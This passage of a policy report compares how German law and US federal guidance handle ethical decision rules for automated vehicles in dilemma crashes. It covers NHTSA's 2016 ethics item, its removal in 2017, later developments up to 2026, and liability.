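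They also wanted a clear statement on whether the number of potential victims matters. They thought it plausible that the Act follows the Constitutional Court and rejects offsetting victims against one another, but they believed developers should not have to guess. In their view, the public sector must settle such questions because companies lack the moral legitimacy.

This criticism is largely right, because manufacturers still have to program the car to do something where the law gives no rule. A possible defence is that the Commission could not agree on all the questions about numbers either, and that parliament was wise not to turn an unresolved dispute into a technical requirement. But that does not explain why parliament left out the basic ban on offsetting victims, which the Commission did agree on. The constitution applies in any case, as Kriebitz and colleagues note, and courts will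 read the Act together with it, though they usually decide only after somebody has died.

The ordinance, which took effect three months after their paper, resolves only a few of these points. Its rule on occupants and outsiders protects all other road users and makes no exception for people who break traffic rules, so a car may not rank a jaywalker below its own passengers. The rule does not cover a choice between the jaywalker and another pedestrian. The Commission's sentence on uninvolved people might have covered that choice, because someone who walks into the road against a red light has helped create the danger.

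Kriebitz and colleagues did not consider these gaps urgent. They saw the Act as a proof of concept for a limited number of vehicles in designated areas, mostly in public transport or company fleets, and expected the questions to matter more once private cars could use the technology.

### Amendments, EU approval and practice up to 2026

The Act required the transport ministry to evaluate it after the end of 2023 and report to the Bundestag, with a possible second evaluation by 2030. It lists the development of autonomous driving, data protection and the lessons from trials as particular topics for evaluation, but not the ethical clauses.

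Parliament's 2026 amendment left those clauses unchanged. Its main change for Level 4 vehicles was to their approval. In the Bundesministerium der Justiz's November 2023 edition of the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)*, a vehicle needed the KBA's operating permit, although the ordinance allowed the KBA to recognise an equivalent permit from another EU country. The Bundestag passed the *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026) on 26 March 2026, and the law is dated 12 May 2026. The amended Road Traffic Act also accepts type approval under EU Regulation 2022/1426, which is valid throughout the Union.

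A vehicle with EU approval must still meet the German ethical clauses, because section 1e(1) requires every Level 4 vehicle to meet the conditions in section 1e(2). The EU regulation similarly prohibits weighting people by personal characteristics and ranking people outside the vehicle below those inside. But an authority in another member state can now grant the approval, and the vehicle then needs no German operating permit. For German requirements with no EU equivalent, the main safeguard may be the manufacturer's binding declaration to the KBA that the vehicle complies, which would be close to American self-certification.

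The effect will be small at first. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, reports that EU type approval so far covers Level 4 vehicles only in small series of up to 1,500. It adds that, according to studies and companies, the biggest obstacle to wider use is the lack of internationally harmonised rules and standards, because manufacturers cannot sell enough vehicles in Germany alone.

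By May 2026, neither Level 3 nor Level 4 systems had reached German roads in significant numbers. The KBA had approved Level 3 systems for production cars from Mercedes-Benz and BMW, but both companies announced in early 2026 that they would drop the systems because of high costs and low demand. The ethical clauses did not apply to these cars.

Level 4 vehicles were running in public transport trials in many German cities. Under the ordinance, the KBA may exempt a trial vehicle from section 1e, including its ethical clauses. The applicant must describe how the vehicle meets the state of the art in light of section 1e(2), and a supervisor must be on site. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste add that some German manufacturers planned to launch robotaxis in Germany in 2026. In regular operation, these fleets would have to comply fully with the ethical clauses.

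## How the US ethics request was made and withdrawn

The 2016 Policy listed ethics among the 15 areas that a company would cover in its safety assessment letter to NHTSA. The U.S. Department of Transportation envisaged one letter for each automated driving system. For each area, the letter would state that the system met the guidance, that it did not, or that the area was not applicable. An authorised company official would add a name, title, signature and date next to each answer. The department wanted the signatures to ensure awareness and oversight inside the company. For ethics, a named official would have vouched that the company had followed item 11, which called for deliberate decisions about conflicts between safety, mobility and legality.

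NHTSA expected the letter at least four months before a company began testing a new automated feature on public roads. It also expected a new letter after any update, including software sent to cars already in use, that materially changed how a vehicle complied with one of the 15 areas. A manufacturer that reprogrammed its cars to swerve where they had braked before would probably have had to send another letter. The ethics item also applied to Level 2 systems, in which a human watches the road.

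The letter was a weak source of information about ethics. NHTSA wanted it to be concise, and item 11 contained no test that a vehicle could pass or fail. A company could have answered "meets" after a few internal discussions without describing any decision rule, although NHTSA reserved the right to ask for more detail.

The letter was voluntary, but NHTSA's list of next steps included a rule to make it mandatory. At a U.S. Senate hearing in 2016, one speaker said the voluntary letter gave carmakers an incentive to certify that they had addressed all relevant issues, including ethics.

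### Did any company file on ethics?

No company's letter answering the ethics item appears to have become public, possibly because of the timetable. The Paperwork Reduction Act requires federal agencies to get clearance from the Office of Management and Budget before they collect information in this way, and the 2016 Policy postponed the letters until NHTSA had it. Companies whose vehicles were already on the road would then have had four more months to submit theirs. NHTSA obtained clearance, valid until 31 August 2018, but replaced the whole policy in September 2017.

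Item 11 came closest to legal force in California. The 2016 Policy's model for the states proposed that companies applying to test vehicles declare that the vehicles followed NHTSA's guidance. According to the R Street Institute's *Coalition provides comments on California's proposed regulations for autonomous vehicles*, California then drafted a rule requiring manufacturers to certify that they were acting in "accordance" with the guidelines. The rule would have turned a voluntary request to consider ethics into a declaration required by state law, without making clear what companies were declaring.

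### What commenters said about item 11

NHTSA received 160 comments on the 2016 Policy, according to its *Automated Driving Systems* (2017), the official notice of the guidance that replaced that policy. Four comments from November 2016 show how widely opinions on the ethics item differed.

Apple (2016), which was then investing in automated systems, commended NHTSA for including ethics and wanted companies to consider it broadly. It named three areas: the effects of algorithmic decisions, privacy and security, and the public good, including jobs and public spaces. Fortune (2016) found the last area intriguing. Apple described the first area more narrowly than item 11 did, referring to the safety, mobility and legality of automated vehicles "and their occupants", whereas the department had also been concerned about surrounding road users. Apple's list of people to consult included industry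 leaders, consumers, federal agencies and experts, but not pedestrians or cyclists.

Apple also supported documenting all 15 areas, but it feared that the letter might work as an approval procedure and stop testing for months while NHTSA read it. It also expected to change its software several times within any four-month period and did not want to write a new letter each time.

Consumer Reports (2016), the product-testing organisation, was pleased to see ethics on the list but disliked the method. It was wary of companies "reaching conflicting or divergent conclusions on their own". It wanted NHTSA to convene an expert working group to recommend common standards for the whole industry, instead of having manufacturers develop ethical guidelines with public input. Germany was doing something close to this at the time, although Consumer Reports did not mention the Commission.

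The strongest opposition came from three free-market and technology policy groups. In *Comments of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, R Street Institute, & TechFreedom*, Scribner, Adams and Szoka (2016) argued that NHTSA had assumed, without evidence, that developers could address ethical questions meaningfully at this stage and that society would benefit if they tried. They considered dilemma situations very rare and believed developers had little expertise in them. They argued that work on such cases could use up resources and delay vehicles that would save lives. They proposed modernising traffic law so that automated vehicles could comply with it more easily.

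Their proposal would deal well with the double-parked vehicle in item 11. A state could allow a car to cross the double yellow line when its lane is blocked and the road ahead is clear, so no programmer would have to decide when to break the law. The proposal would not help much when a car must hit one of two people, because traffic law mostly covers right of way and seldom whom to hit. Their argument that such cases are rare is stronger, but a car that cannot stop will still hit somebody, whether or not its makers spent money on deciding whom it should hit.

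Smith and Verdi (2016) wrote three sentences about ethics in *Comments from the Future of Privacy Forum*, a ten-page submission that otherwise concerned data. They thanked NHTSA for recognising this important and challenging topic and said they looked forward to discussing it.

The commenters also disagreed about the letter. Consumer Reports feared that companies would submit the bare minimum and wanted NHTSA to prescribe minimum responses by rule to prevent mere "checking the boxes". Scribner and colleagues expected long, legalistic answers, because much of the guidance consisted of recommendations that nobody could simply meet or fail. Either way, NHTSA would have had difficulty telling whether a company had complied. The problem was probably worst for ethics, since a crash test or a cybersecurity standard at least gives the agency and the company something to refer to.

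### The 2017 guidance

The Trump administration took office in January 2017, and that September NHTSA issued new guidance, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*. It reduced the 15 areas to 12 "safety design elements", dropping ethical considerations, privacy, and registration and certification. The guidance is "entirely voluntary, with no compliance requirement or enforcement mechanism", and NHTSA strongly encouraged the states not to write it into their laws.

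A voluntary safety self-assessment took the place of the letter. The two differ in several ways that matter for ethics:

| | Safety assessment letter (2016) | Voluntary safety self-assessment (2017) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Areas | 15, including ethics | 12, without ethics |
| Recipient | NHTSA | The public |
| Possible answers | Meets, does not meet, not applicable | Considered, not applicable |
| Signature for each area | Yes | Not requested |
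| Timing | Four months before road testing | Encouraged before testing, but no need to delay |
| Future | NHTSA planned a rule to make it mandatory | No mechanism to compel it |

Publication was an improvement because it let pedestrians read a company's self-assessment. But companies no longer had a box for reporting that they had not followed the guidance, and they could describe their approach without revealing proprietary information, which a manufacturer could reasonably take to include its decision rules.

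The twelfth element, on federal, state and local laws, keeps most of the old item 10, including the case of a car that has to cross double lines to pass a broken-down vehicle. The guidance therefore still covered part of item 11's subject, namely some conflicts between safety and traffic law. It dropped the passage on conflicts between people and the request that companies develop their decision rules openly, with input from those whom the vehicles might injure.

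Ethics also remained in the first endnote, where NHTSA acknowledged that privacy and ethical considerations "are also important elements for entities to deliberate" and referred readers to its website. The Future of Privacy Forum's *First Take*, published the day after the guidance, found the explanation for the removed sections there, in a long series of questions and answers that readers had to expand one by one. According to the passage it quotes, those sections "remain important and are areas for further discussion and research", but the guidance was to focus on topics that were readier to implement in the near term.

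### The arguments over the removal

NHTSA's stated reason was thus that ethics was not ready, but its official notice does not mention ethics. The notice says only that the changes drew on the comments, public meetings, congressional hearings and activity in the states. The guidance says its 12 elements represent "the consensus across the industry" about the most important aspects of design, so an item on which companies had not agreed was unlikely to be included.

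In *NHTSA Releases Improved Federal Automated Driving System Guidance*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute welcomed the result and noted that NHTSA had largely adopted its recommendations. It defended the removal of ethics by saying there was "no consensus on what constitutes an appropriate ethical framework". Ten months earlier, the institute and its partners had instead argued mainly that the problem was too rare and that developers lacked the necessary expertise.

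The German Commission's own disagreement over numbers of victims shows that there was no consensus. But item 11 called for rules that would be broadly acceptable, which is a way of working towards consensus and does not presuppose one. The lack of consensus is a good reason not to prescribe a decision rule, but a much weaker reason not to ask companies which rule they use. Consumer Reports had the same worry about divergent answers and concluded that NHTSA should do more.

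The institute would have had a better argument if it had relied on the difficulty of compliance. Without an agreed framework, no official can say what "meets this guidance area" means, and a state that copied the checklist into law would have imposed a duty that no one could define. California's draft rule made this a realistic concern, but the institute overstated it by claiming that the 2016 Policy had urged the states to make the letter mandatory. The sentence it quoted comes from NHTSA's list of its own next steps. The policy's suggestion to the states was the declaration in test applications.

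Critics of the new guidance mostly objected to the loss of the privacy item. In *NHTSA Revised Automated Vehicle Policy Lacks Privacy Safeguards, Senate Considers Draft Bill* (2017), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) complained that the guidance lacked mandatory standards and left consumer privacy to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Future of Privacy Forum listed ethics among the deleted items but discussed only privacy. It called the absence of privacy notable but conceded that the change might clarify which agency was responsible.

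NHTSA's reasons for dropping privacy do not apply to ethics. It argued that privacy was "not directly relevant to motor vehicle safety" and that the FTC was the main agency for it. This was debatable, since the FTC's director of consumer protection, Rich (2016), had written to support including privacy in the 2016 guidance, but privacy did have another federal regulator. The Competitive Enterprise Institute made a similar point about registration, which it considered a matter for the states. It would be hard to argue that a decision about whom a car hits is irrelevant to vehicle safety. Nobody named another agency to handle choices between harms, and no other federal body took over the item when NHTSA dropped it.

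### Federal documents from 2018 to 2026

The department's next policy, in October 2018, built on the 2017 guidance and left its 12 elements in place. In January 2020, the White House and the department published ten principles for federal work on automated vehicles, which included privacy but not ethics. The three goals of the department's January 2021 plan were to promote collaboration and transparency, modernize regulation, and prepare the transport system.

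NHTSA had meanwhile begun to consider binding rules. In December 2020 it published an advance notice, which precedes any proposed regulation, on a safety framework for automated driving systems (NHTSA, 2020). The notice divided the driving task into sensing, perception, planning and control. Decisions about whom to endanger would fall under planning, so a planning standard could in principle cover them.

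The 2021 crash-reporting order is binding, but it does not require companies to explain which other manoeuvres the software evaluated or why it did not select them. An investigator who suspected that a fleet was systematically protecting its passengers by putting cyclists at greater risk would have to infer this from many crash reports or demand the software from the company.

In April 2025 the department announced a new framework with three principles: the safety of vehicles already operating, the removal of unnecessary regulatory barriers, and commercial deployment. The self-assessments continued alongside it. NHTSA's 2025 *Supporting Statements Part A VSSA* justifies collecting them by citing the agency's task of reducing deaths and injuries. The federal National Strategy of 3 September 2026 creates no binding obligations, so manufacturers remain as free in dilemma situations as before.

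### What limits programming choices instead

NHTSA can order a recall over a decision rule if the rule plainly adds to the harm. In October 2023, for example, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change the software.

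Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible, because a stationary car in a traffic lane is a danger to others. Cruise's software applied this rule in a case where it was terrible. The warning in Item 11 was about this kind of rule, which has ethical consequences that nobody intended. The recall corrected it, but only after a person had been seriously injured. The case was easy to judge because staying still would have been better for the victim and hardly worse for anyone else. In the invented town, where swerving kills one person and staying in lane kills two, NHTSA would find it much harder to call either response a defect.

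After the San Francisco crash, California suspended Cruise's permits within the month, before the recall. States can also change their traffic rules, and they decide who pays after a crash. In its 2017 guidance, NHTSA advised states to begin considering how to divide liability among owners, operators, passengers and manufacturers.

Liability suits put pressure on manufacturers even where no regulator has a rule. In many states, a person suing over a product's design must show that a reasonable alternative would have avoided the injury. The family of the pedestrian on the pavement could argue that the car should have stayed in its lane, and the families of the two people in the lane could argue that it should have swerved. Juries might accept both arguments in different cases. A cautious manufacturer would probably have the car brake in lane, because a car that kept to its own side of the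 kerb is easier to defend. If so, American liability law would lead to roughly the same behaviour as the German ordinance, but it would not set a published rule or exclude distinctions by age.

Self-assessments add little on ethics. It has never been one of their headings, so a company that discusses it does so by choice, and NHTSA does not approve what it writes. The carmakers' association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, has not offered a common position. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About Automated Vehicles* mentions ethics together with liability in a question about issues that "are not resolved yet".

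### Competency standards and the SELF DRIVE bill

The House of Representatives passed a first SELF DRIVE Act in September 2017, a week before the new guidance appeared. The bill would have set up an advisory group and required manufacturers to produce a privacy plan, but it never became law. Some proposals at the time would have made the safety assessments mandatory. In July 2025, the Congressional Research Service still listed as a policy question whether existing statutes and regulations were adequate for automated vehicles.

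A new SELF DRIVE bill has since come before Congress, and federal competency standards for automated driving systems are still being planned. As first drafted, the bill would require a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to operate. Safety cases normally address total risk, so a manufacturer could make a successful one for a car that causes few deaths, regardless of who dies.

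Competency standards would be similarly limited if they tested only traffic skills such as yielding to pedestrians or passing roadworks. They would make dilemma situations rarer, which is also the aim of the Commission's Rule 5. To test how a vehicle chooses in a dilemma, NHTSA would have to include scenarios in which the vehicle cannot avoid harming someone, and decide which responses should fail.
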